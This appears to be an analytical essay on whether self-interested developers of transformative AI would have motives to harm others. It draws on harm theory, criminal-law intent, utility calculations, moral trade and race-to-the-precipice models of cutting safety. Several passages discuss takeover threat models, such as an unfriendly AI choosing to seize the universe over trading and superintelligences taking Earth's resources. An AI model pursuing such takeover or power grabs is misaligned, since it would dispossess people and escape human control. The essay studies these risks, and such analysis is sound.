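# Do self-interested developers of transformative AI have motives to harm others?

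## What counts as a motive to harm

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and the one that succeeds may become richer and more powerful than any firm or state has ever been. Whether the people in charge would then have reasons to harm everyone else is a separate question from whether an AI system might have dangerous aims of its own.

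Suppose a company is a few weeks from finishing an AI system that could outproduce the rest of the world. The system will design medicines, run factories and write software more cheaply than human workers. The owners are neither cruel nor especially generous. They will be able to make almost anything, so they will have little need to take things from others, and it is not obvious what they would gain by hurting anyone. But they may fear a rival who is a month behind, want to stay above other people, or not care whether they hurt those who get in their way.

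In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to bring power as well as wealth. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that the first one would quite possibly have no rival and could thwart any attempt to stop it from reaching its goal. He worried that its makers might build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it, and also that they might make honest mistakes in its design. A system that serves only its owners would not necessarily hurt anyone, and whether it does depends on how harm is defined.

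A developer is the company, state project or small group that builds transformative AI and decides how to use it. A self-interested developer gives much more weight to its own outcomes than to other people's, though it may still give theirs some weight.

### Worse off than what

To harm people is to leave them worse off, and the usual comparison is with what would otherwise have happened. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this formally: an event *e* is overall harmful for a person *S* if and only if *S* is better off in the closest possible world where *e* does not occur than *S* is as a result of *e*. The closest possible world is the one most like ours in which *e* is missing. So if a developer buys up a region's electricity and the local bakeries close, whether this harmed the bakers depends on how they would have done had the developer stayed away. Adam Wingårdh, a critic of such accounts,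 writes in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that they are still dominant.

A judgment of harm can depend on whether we compare people's situation with the past or with what would have happened without the alleged cause. Patten's *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?* distinguishes these two comparisons. They differ more when an economy is growing fast. If AI would have doubled everyone's income but a developer's conduct limits the rise to 10 percent, the developer has harmed people even though they are richer than last year.

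A developer that only fails to help is harder to judge. Hanna discusses a case in which Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker talks him into keeping them. The philosopher Ben Bradley objects that the counterfactual account implies that Batman harms Robin, when all he did was withhold a present. Hanna replies that the account does not count every withheld benefit as a harm, but accepts that Robin suffers a small one if Batman would have given him the clubs had he not changed his mind. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps its profits does harm if it was about to share them and changed its mind, but not if it was never going to share them.

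Measuring harm against what people would otherwise have had may seem too lenient toward those who already hold all the power. Pogge, writing about world poverty, uses a different baseline. He argues that the rich harm the global poor insofar as the poor are worse off than anyone would be under a just global order. On a baseline like his, people are harmed when they get less than they are entitled to, regardless of what they would otherwise have had.

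The two baselines give different answers in a case from Robert Nozick, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion. A slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave could expect, since refusing leaves him no worse off than on any other day, but it is a threat compared with the life without beatings he is entitled to. Nozick proposed that when the baselines give different answers, we should use the one the recipient of the proposal would prefer. The same problem arises if a developer's machines produce all the food and the developer offers some of it to people without work in return for their votes. The deal makes them better off if they would otherwise have no food, but if they have a right to food anyway, the developer is threatening to starve them.

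People disagree about what others are entitled to. Patten uses invented numbers to make this point against Pogge. If eighteen million people a year die of poverty under the present international rules, and only two million would die under fair ones, then the present rules cause sixteen million of those deaths. Patten doesn't believe fair rules would save that many people, because domestic politics also matters. Pogge could instead define a just order as one in which nobody needlessly falls below a minimum. But ending harm would then mean ending poverty by definition, so a modest duty not to harm would become a demanding duty to help.

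The counterfactual baseline is usually the better guide to motive, because what a developer can gain from an act depends on what the act changes. Entitlement matters most once a developer already controls what other people need to live.

### Motives in one formula

A developer has a motive to harm when an act that leaves others worse off raises the developer's own expected utility, which is the value it places on the possible results, each weighted by its probability. An incentive is something outside the developer, such as a contract that pays only the first company to deliver, or a fine for cutting corners. Incentives shape motives, but the same contract may motivate one owner and not another. Having a motive to harm is also different from being able to. The company in the example might be able to shut down hospitals on another continent but have no reason to do it, while a bankrupt competitor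 might have a strong reason to sabotage that company but lack the means. Even a developer with both motive and ability may do something else if a harmless act has higher expected utility.

A single formula is enough to compare the motives:

utility = own outcome + *a* × others' outcome

The letter *a* stands for the developer's regard for others. It is positive for an altruist, zero for an indifferent person, and negative for a spiteful person. Economists have used this form to explain behavior in laboratory games. *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine 1998) treats a player's payoff as linear in the player's own income and the opponent's, with a weight on the opponent's income that differs from person to person. Levine estimated how altruism and spite vary in the population partly from ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a division of money and both get nothing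 if the other refuses.

Let *G* be the developer's gain from an act and *L* the loss to everyone else. The act changes the developer's utility by *G* − *aL*, so the developer has a motive to harm whenever *G* is greater than *aL*. Suppose an act costs other people $100 billion and *a* is 0.1, so the developer counts a dollar lost by others as ten cents of its own. The developer then counts the total loss as $10 billion. If it gains $20 billion from the act, it is $10 billion better off by its own reckoning, while the world is $80 billion poorer. For any gain between $10 billion and $100 billion, the act destroys more than it yields, yet the developer has a motive to do it despite having some concern for others.

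If *a* is 0, any gain is enough to motivate the act, and with no gain the developer has no reason to act either way. If *a* is −0.1, the developer would spend up to $10 billion of its own money to cause the loss. If the act has only a one-in-ten chance of causing the $100 billion loss, a developer with an *a* of 0.1 counts it as $1 billion, so a smaller gain is enough to motivate the act. Whatever the developer itself would lose in a disaster is subtracted from *G*.

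The formula is crude. It treats the billionth dollar as mattering as much as the first, which is false for most wants. It also uses a single number for everyone else, which is misleading because a founder may be warm towards the public and bitter about a former partner. The value of *a* can also change. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* uses the same expression, written as *u* = *m* + *θy*, where *m* is my material payoff, *y* is yours, and *θ* is an emotional state that depends partly on how you have treated me. *θ* is positive when I feel gratitude and negative when I feel resentment.

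### A ladder of responsibility

A loss of $100 billion counts the same in the formula whether the developer wanted it, used it or overlooked it, and the harm to the victims is the same. Hanna warns against our tendency to call an act harmful because we think it wrong or badly meant. He agrees with Bradley that a boulder that falls on someone harms her just as it would if someone had pushed it. Intentions do make a large difference to blame. Suppose a town loses electricity in midwinter and several people die. The developer's part could be any of the following:

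- Harm as an end: the owner hates the people of the town and orders a blackout to make them suffer.
- Harm as a means: the owner orders the blackout to frighten the government into signing a contract.
- Harm foreseen but not intended: the owner diverts the town's electricity to a data centre, knowing that the town will go dark.
- Recklessness: engineers warn that the company's grid software may well fail in the cold, and the owner releases it anyway to get ahead of a rival.
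- Negligence: nobody at the company thinks about cold weather, though any competent engineer would have.
- Accident: the company tests the software with proper care, and a fault that nobody could have expected brings down the grid.

Most of these distinctions have a counterpart in criminal law. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, someone who causes a harm as an end or as a means acts purposely, because the harm is his "conscious object". Someone who is aware that a harm is practically certain to follow acts knowingly. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence is a gross failure, by the standard of a reasonable person, to notice such a risk. If a statute doesn't specify the required state of mind, guilt requires at least recklessness.

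In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff distinguishes a means from a side effect by asking whether the act would have failed if the effect had not come about. In his example, a Mr Barrett tried to free his friends from jail by exploding a bomb against the prison wall, and killed twelve people living nearby. Barrett meant to blow a hole in the wall. His plan would have succeeded just as well if nobody had died, so he did not intend the deaths, even if he foresaw them. By the same test, the town's loss of power is a means for the owner who wants a contract, because he fails if the lights stay on, but a side effect for the owner who wants electricity, because he loses nothing if the town finds another supply.

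Duff still holds Barrett fully responsible, provided he knew people would die. Duff contrasts the deaths with the footprints a man leaves when he crosses a snowy lawn. The man knows he will leave them, but nobody asks him to justify them, because there is normally no reason against making them. Deaths are a reason against setting off a bomb, so the bomber has to answer for them. An indifferent developer, with an *a* of 0, gives other people's losses no more weight than footprints, but on Duff's account that attitude does not change what the developer has to answer for.

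Many philosophers think that the difference between means and side effects can also decide whether an act is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The standard illustration is a pair of bombers who kill equal numbers of civilians, one to break the enemy's morale and the other while hitting a military target. The principle does less to excuse the owner of the data centre than it might seem to, because its defenders also require that the good be in proportion to the harm and that the agent try to keep the harm small, even if he must sacrifice something to do so.

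English courts give foresight more weight than Duff's test does. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him of murder. The House of Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter because the judge had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. It held that a result counts as intended if the person foresaw it as virtually certain, but not if they foresaw only a substantial risk of it.

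This boundary matters because much of the harm that people fear from AI is uncertain. A developer who sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster and goes ahead does not intend the disaster under the *Woollin* test, however selfish their reasons. They could instead be accused of recklessness, which depends on whether the risk was justified.

These distinctions are not perfectly sharp. Some harms are so closely tied to the chosen means that calling them side effects seems artificial, and philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the two. Joshua Knobe's psychological research, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Observers who distrust a company will therefore tend to mistake carelessness for intent, and its admirers may make the opposite mistake.

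A low regard for others can also cause carelessness. *TASRA* (2023) classifies society-wide harms from AI, largely by what a system's creators intended. Its categories include systems whose effects turn out bigger or worse than their creators expected, and wilful indifference. Indifference makes the unexpected harms more likely, because a company that is already profiting is slow to change course when its staff detect a risk. From outside, the result may look like plain negligence. Another category covers harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from different companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes.

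### Whose motives

Even a single company may not have a single intention. In late 2026 the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot among the strongest in China. Their control structures are quite different. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls xAI. Under the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the for-profit company. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors. Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund he founded.

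A founder with a secure majority can give up profit for fame, principle or a grudge. Outside investors mostly want a return, but an investor who owns shares in many industries also loses money when an AI company damages those industries, and so has a selfish reason to restrain it. Employees often hold shares, and they have reputations and consciences. Governments want military strength and tax revenue, and they have to deal with voters who lose their jobs. The *a* of "the developer" is the *a* of whoever prevails in a particular decision, who may not be the person with formal authority. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

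## The argument from abundance

The main reason to think that a winner would leave other people alone is that there would be plenty for everyone. Bostrom makes this point while discussing what goals to give a superintelligence. He believes that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of what it provides. But he argues that if the benefits are vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life, so making sure that everyone gets something may matter more than the exact division.

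He expects a superintelligence to end aging and disease, to build almost anything by arranging molecules, and to send self-copying probes to other stars. Running a second copy of the AI would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware. If all this made the economy a million times larger than it is today, a winner could keep 99.9 percent of it, and the rest would still make everyone else about a thousand times richer on average.

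Bostrom was writing about fair division, not predicting that developers would share, but his reasoning suggests an argument about their motives. If a tiny share is enough for a very good life, the winning developer gains almost nothing by taking such a share from other people.

### Six premises

The argument about motives depends on six premises:

1. The developer's wants are satiable, which means that a small part of the available resources can almost fully meet them. A developer whose wants have no limit can always use what other people have.
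2. The developer has already won. While the race is on, it may gain a great deal by cutting corners or hurting a competitor, however generous it could afford to be afterwards.
3. Nobody left can threaten it. A winner that wants nothing from other people may still attack them if it expects them to attack first.
4. Its wants do not depend on others having less. Abundance cannot satisfy someone who wants to be richer than everybody else.
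5. It has some regard for others. Leaving them a share costs a little, and a developer that gives their welfare no weight has no reason to pay even that.
6. The system does what the developer intends. Otherwise people may come to harm although nobody had a motive to hurt them.

If all six are true, the developer has little to gain from harming others and at least some reason not to. If any of them is false, abundance is no longer a good reason to expect the developer to avoid harm, though it may still harm no one.

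Someone who has already won has few of the usual excuses for violence. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 exchange of blog posts between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, Yudkowsky asked Hanson to imagine being handed unlimited power. A person with that power would not need to crush enemies and could not claim that he must watch people in case they rebel. If he did these things anyway, he would simply be a tyrant who enjoys power.

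Hanson answered with a story about a dozen people standing around a ring of power on a pedestal. If he thought someone else was about to seize the ring and would use it worse than he would, he would grab it first. He accepted that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully and look for good advice. His values are the same throughout, but he has a reason to fight only while the ring is still on the pedestal.

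Victory also frees the developer from other people's control. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that even particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable, because it isn't in their interest. They depend on customers and employees, and they fear the police. Grace suspects that such incentives would restrain a narrower range of characters if the agents were more capable. A developer that has won and that nobody can threaten no longer has these incentives, so its regard for others has to restrain it as their power over it once did.

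Later sections test the second to sixth premises. The first premise concerns what people want when they can have almost anything, and a simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on it.

### Half or all

Suppose that the whole prize is 1,000,000 units of resources. The developer can safely keep half and leave the rest to other people, or it can gamble on taking everything. If the gamble fails, it ends up with 1 unit, which is about what a comfortable person has today. For the moment, assume that it cares only about its own outcome. If *p* is the chance of failure and *u* is the utility of an amount, the gamble is worth taking when

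(1 − *p*) × *u*(1,000,000) + *p* × *u*(1) > *u*(500,000)

A developer whose wants are linear values each additional unit as much as the last. It compares 500,000 units with an average of roughly (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000, so it will gamble as long as the risk, *p*, is no more than about 50 percent.

Economists often assume instead that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. Each doubling then adds the same amount of utility, whether it takes someone from 1 unit to 2 or from 500,000 to 1,000,000. The natural logarithm of 1 is 0, that of 500,000 is about 13.12 and that of 1,000,000 is about 13.82. The gamble raises expected utility only if (1 − *p*) × 13.82 is more than 13.12, so the developer will accept at most about a 5 percent risk of losing everything.

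Greater abundance makes this second developer more careful, but only slowly. If the prize were a trillion units, it would accept a risk of about 2.5 percent to get the other half. The developer with linear wants would still accept 50 percent, because the second half of the prize is always worth as much to it as the first.

Logarithmic wants are not really satiable, however. A thousand units give such a developer only half the utility of a million, and it would always like to double what it has. Wants are truly satiable only if utility approaches a ceiling, as in *u* = *x* / (*x* + 100), where *x* is the number of units. A hundred units bring this developer halfway to the ceiling, and 10,000 bring it to 99 percent. It would gamble for the second half of the prize only if the risk of failure were below about 1 in 10,000.

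Even this developer gains slightly from taking the rest, and would take it if doing so carried no risk and nobody else's welfare counted. But when wants are satisfied quickly, very little regard for others is enough to stop it. Suppose the developer with logarithmic wants has 1,000,000 units and can give 1,000 of them to the rest of humanity, treated as one person who has 1 unit. The gift lowers the developer's utility by 0.001 and raises the other person's by 6.9. The developer will give if its regard for others, the *a* of the earlier formula, is more than about one seven-thousandth. If utility instead equals the number of units held, the developer loses 1,000 and the other person gains 1,000, so the developer would give only if it cared about others at least as much as about itself.

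### Who has linear wants

On this account, an ordinary selfish founder who wants good houses, good doctors and famous friends is not much of a problem. Grace points out that an agent has little reason to seize everything if its wants are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. For example, a player who mainly wants to win a timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to get better at chess. People often have goals for years ahead, but rarely for a hundred years.

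Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues, however, that selfish wants can coherently be linear in resources, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much to the person who has them. Someone might think that 2,000 years of bliss, or 2,000 blissful copies of himself, would be twice as good as 1,000. He might also collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more and more shrines to himself while knowing that they do nobody any good.

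Linear wants are probably more common among people who serve something larger than themselves. A religious leader may want as many worshippers as possible, the founder of a dynasty may want his descendants to rule every habitable planet, and an ideologue may think each new society living by his principles is as valuable as the last. Some altruists have linear wants too, such as total utilitarians, who think the best world is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing and so value a second galaxy of happy beings as much as the first. A developer with that aim might regret losses to people now alive but still accept them as small compared with the gain.

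Such people can come into conflict without disliking each other. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy with a universe of red cubes. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, each person has a reason to take the other's.

Most people have several kinds of wants, and this weakens the first premise more than the existence of a few fanatics does. Suppose that a developer has logarithmic wants for its own comfort and also a pet project that adds 0.001 to its utility for every unit spent. When the developer has only 1 unit, spending a little more on itself is worth a thousand times as much as spending it on the project. It therefore spends its first 1,000 units on itself and everything beyond that on the project. With 1,000,000 units, it spends 99.9 percent of its fortune on the project.

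Its attitude to risk also changes. Given a choice between half the prize for certain and a gamble for all of it, this developer would accept a risk of failure of up to 49.7 percent, almost the same as someone whose wants are entirely linear. Nobody could have learned this from its spending when it had 100 units. The first premise therefore has to be true of all the developer's wants, including weak ones that it has never had the resources to pursue.

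The same reasoning also gives some reason for hope. Forethought notes that selfish wants are usually satisfied sooner than altruistic ones, so a person with even a weak desire to do good should eventually devote almost all of an enormous fortune to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources will go to whichever wants are satisfied last, if people decide deliberately how to use those resources. They doubt that these wants will be altruistic, since they might just as easily be for copies, shrines or the spread of a creed.

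### Ten or a thousand

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined an unfriendly AI, meaning one whose goals leave no room for human welfare, with a decisive lead over everyone else. It would get 10 units of utility from sharing its technology and trading, or 1,000 from taking over the universe. He expected it to take over, and asked whether Hanson disagreed. Hanson replied that an AI that sees itself in a total war would of course fight, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly".

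Yudkowsky did not claim that everyone would make this choice. A day later he gave examples of the agents he had in mind, such as an AI that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips, and he assumed that they had not already bound themselves by a treaty. He wrote that other possible agents would not kill, starve or control anyone given the same opportunity. The payoffs are those of someone who values the whole universe a hundred times as much as what trade would bring, and human beings can differ from such an agent in several ways.

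One difference is how quickly wants run out. Suppose trade brings a developer 10,000 units and conquest brings 1,000,000. With linear wants, conquest is worth 100 times as much as trade, as in Yudkowsky's example. With logarithmic wants, it is worth only 1.5 times as much. With wants that approach a ceiling under the formula above, it is worth about 1 percent more.

The size of the share a developer can keep peacefully matters just as much. The table below shows the greatest risk of falling back to 1 unit that a developer with no regard for others would accept in trying to take all 1,000,000 units.

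| Developer's wants | Can safely keep 99.9% | Can safely keep half | Can safely keep 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
| Logarithmic, with a weak linear want | 0.1% | 49.7% | 98.4% |
| Logarithmic | 0.007% | 5% | 33% |
| Approaching a ceiling | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Yudkowsky's payoffs correspond to the top right corner of the table, where the developer would take a 99 percent chance of ruin for a 1 percent chance of everything. The middle column makes logarithmic wants look safer than they are. A developer with such wants is cautious when it can keep half the prize, but if other people are going to claim 99 percent of it, the developer will accept a one-in-three risk of losing everything to keep it all.

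The left-hand column is closest to what Bostrom had in mind, because other people ask for only a tiny share. Even a developer with linear wants will then take hardly any risk to get the rest. This is the best form of the argument from abundance, since it depends less on what the developer wants than on how little others need. But it works only as long as taking their share is risky. A developer who has no regard for others and can take the last thousandth without risk has a sufficient motive to do so, whether the developer's wants are linear or logarithmic.

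A human developer would therefore have payoffs like 10 and 1,000 only under fairly special conditions. It would have to have wants that hardly run out, expect peaceful trade to leave it with a small part of the prize, and care almost nothing for the people it would dispossess. Conquest would also have to use up few resources. These payoffs fit a zealot who wants to fill the universe with one kind of thing much better than they fit a greedy person who wants to live well.

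### What very rich people do with their money

Today's billionaires can afford nearly every ordinary comfort, so their behavior is some evidence of what people want once they are rich. According to Forethought, wealth correlates very little with the share of it that people give away, and within rich countries the correlation may even be negative. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 percent. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill cautiously conclude that even vastly greater wealth may not much increase the share that people spend on altruistic ends.

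The figures are evidence against the idea that selfish wants run out. If they did, billionaires would have little reason to keep most of their money. Some may want to keep control of a company, leave a fortune to their children or stay ahead of other billionaires. Others may be planning to give more later, and Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that patient altruists have a reason to save and invest first. We can't tell which of these motives people have from a low rate of giving in one year.

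Bostrom's argument doesn't require the winner to be very generous. If a winner gave away 6 percent of the income of an economy a million times the size of today's, everyone else would share 60,000 times what the world now produces. People that rich would hardly care that the winner had kept the other 94 percent, unless they minded being so much less powerful.

It would be rash to rely on this figure, because it is a total for thousands of people, some of whom may give nothing. If one person wins, the outcome depends on that person's character. Donors today also choose who gets their money, and many gain tax relief and a better reputation from giving. A winner who does not depend on anyone would need neither. However, a billionaire does not harm anyone merely by giving nothing to charity, and most stingy rich people do not rob others.

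Present behavior may also be a poor guide because money cannot yet buy things like an extra thousand years of life or a second copy of oneself. Bostrom thinks that superintelligence would offer indefinite lifespans, much greater mental capacities and the chance to move one's mind onto a computer, where it could be copied. Someone who expects to live for a million years, in ten thousand copies, could use far more than someone with eighty years to live. The technologies that would make a tiny share enough for a very good life would therefore also give people new reasons to want a large one.

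### Trade between people with different values

A developer with linear wants might still leave other people what they need if those people have something to offer in return. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes a bargain between Victoria, who cares a lot about animals, and Paul, who doesn't think that animals matter morally. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1 percent of her income, several hundred dollars a year, to fighting poverty. Neither would have done this without the bargain. Paul thinks the donation is well worth his small sacrifice, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

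Groups competing for power can also gain from compromise. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies this idea to deep ecologists and animal welfarists, and recommends moral tolerance, democracy and global governance to encourage such bargains.

Forethought extends this to the distant future. Suppose that most people want a good version of ordinary life, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, both get nearly everything they hoped for. A developer that wants to build as many monuments as possible, and doesn't mind where, could likewise leave the Earth to the people who live there, who care about it far more than the developer does. Sometimes both sides can use the same resources. People who value only pleasure and people who value wisdom might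 agree to create beings who are both very happy and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent advisers would find many more deals of this kind, and that people could make unbreakable contracts.

The gains are likely to be small when both sides have linear wants and each wants to use resources in one particular way. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob agree that worship is important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Bob's values look more like Annie's than Claudia's do, but Annie has less to gain from a deal with him because no act of worship can serve both gods. A developer that wants to turn all available matter into monuments has the same problem with a rival who wants to turn it all into temples.

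A trading partner must also have something to sell. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that this protects weak parties less than people think, because the usual calculation assumes that everyone's labor continues to exist and leaves out the option of taking their land for another use. Horses could still work after engines arrived, but feeding them was not always profitable, and some were sent to glue factories. Yudkowsky is writing about superintelligences that might want the sunlight falling on the Earth, but the reasoning applies equally to a human who owns a superintelligence and has no use for other people.

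Hanson was more hopeful about people with nothing to sell. He expected future societies to go on enforcing limited property rights, for instance to land or sunlight, to keep the peace. People who no longer produced anything would then receive a tiny fraction of future income, which would be plenty to live on because total income would be so large. This leads to Bostrom's conclusion without requiring anyone to be kind. But it assumes that many powerful parties need to keep the peace with one another, and a single developer with no rivals would not need to.

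Bargaining can also create a motive for harm. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. She gains nothing from the cruelty, but she may have to carry it out to make her next threat believable. If Bob cared less, she would have no reason to do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats closely, and they are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. They also think trade is less likely to lead to a good future if only a few people have power, because fewer values will then have anyone to bargain for them.

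Whether a developer will agree to share depends heavily on when the bargaining takes place. Many people want comfort and security first, and have some further aim that only a huge fortune would let them pursue. If they made a deal now, the comforts alone might give them most of what they want, and they would give up distant galaxies for little in return. Once they are very rich, they already have the comforts, and Forethought expects their remaining wants to be linear and much harder to satisfy. A developer that would readily agree to share before it wins, when it could still end up with 1 unit, may therefore be reluctant to accept the same terms afterwards.

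## Cutting safety to win a race

Even a developer that would gladly share the abundance it gained from winning the race may have a motive to harm others before it wins. Testing an AI system and fixing the problems found take time. If a rival is only a month behind, the developer may release the system before finishing either job. It need not wish anyone ill, and it would suffer with everyone else if the system went out of control. But if hurrying raises its own expected utility and exposes other people to more danger, it has a motive to harm them.

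The standard model of this problem comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Skipping precautions gains a team little when *μ* is large, because differences in capability usually decide the race, but it can easily change who wins when *μ* is small and the teams are close together.

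A team gets a utility of 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

### How far the teams cut

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The teams then all face the same choice, so they settle on the same level of safety, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

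To find that level, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. If it wins, it gets 1 with probability *s*, and if a rival wins, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. Winning is therefore worth *se* more than losing, and the shortcut brings an expected gain of *ε* × *se*/*μ*. But the team might have won without the shortcut, and in that case it has only made its own system more dangerous. This happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the two are equal:

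*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, even a small first cut to safety isn't worth making, so the teams choose total safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). When *μ* and *e* are both 1, that probability is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

When two teams both maintain total safety, each has a 50 percent chance of success, meaning that it wins without causing a disaster. If one team lowers its safety to 0.99, it wins about 51 percent of the time, and its chance of success rises to about 50.5 percent. The other team can gain by doing the same, and the incentive to cut safety disappears only when both have reached 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, but half of the winning systems now cause a disaster, so each team's chance of success has fallen to 25 percent. With five teams, it falls from 20 percent to 4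 percent. All the teams would have done better if they had stayed careful, but none of them can gain by becoming careful alone.

### Self-preservation and enmity

Selfish teams in the model cut safety even though a disaster would give them a payoff of 0, the lowest possible. They do so because a team's own precautions protect it only if it wins, and each cut makes it more likely to win. If it loses, a careless winner can still cause a disaster. Even when *e* is below 1, which makes a disaster strictly worse than losing, the teams cut safety as long as *μ* is below *en*.

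During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth, and he privately urged the American government to delay the bomb while scientists checked. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, recount that the calculations made this look improbable, but that Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. The government hurried partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. The American project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose.

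The model leaves out everyone who is not in the race, so a disaster that bankrupts the winner has the same payoffs as one that also kills a billion bystanders. If the teams instead care about bystanders enough to value a disaster at −*D*, the safety they choose rises to *μ*(1 + *D*)/(*en*). For five teams with *μ* and *e* equal to 1, *D* would have to reach 4 before they took no risk, which means each team would have to mind the harm to outsiders four times as much as it values its own success. Concern for others therefore makes a race safer, but the small amount that was enough to make a satisfied winner generous may not be enough to make a competitor careful.

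Enmity is a misleading name for *e*, because a team can have a high *e* without hating anyone. A company may expect to go bankrupt if a rival wins, a government may expect to be at the rival's mercy, and a philanthropist may believe that the rival would use the AI to set up a dictatorship. Any of them could have the same *e* as a founder with a grudge, and would then cut safety by the same amount. Lowering *e* makes the race safer whatever made it high, but we can't tell from a high *e* whether a developer is malicious. Armstrong and colleagues set aside values above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed.

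A team that knowingly accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster is reckless, but it does not intend the disaster by Duff's test. This is because cutting safety would help the team win just as much if the system worked perfectly.

### When rivals can see each other

The race usually becomes more dangerous when the teams know more. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams take the greatest risks, because they would rarely win by being careful. With two teams and an *e* of 1, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2, up to a maximum of 1. A disaster is likely only if both teams are weak.

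If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up stops competing when the two are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*. A leader with an *e* of 1 and a lead of 0.1 must therefore drop its safety to 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can choose total safety.

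The table gives the probability of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when *e* is 1.

| Teams | *μ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

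When *μ* is 2, two teams that don't know either team's capability take no risk, because each has an even chance of winning and a small cut in safety seldom changes the result. If they know each other's capabilities, then three times out of four the gap between them is less than 1, and in those cases the leader cuts safety to stay ahead.

The pattern has exceptions. When *μ* and *e* are both low, public information can be safer than private information. When teams know only their own capability, extra competitors sometimes reduce the risk. With a *μ* of 10, for example, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

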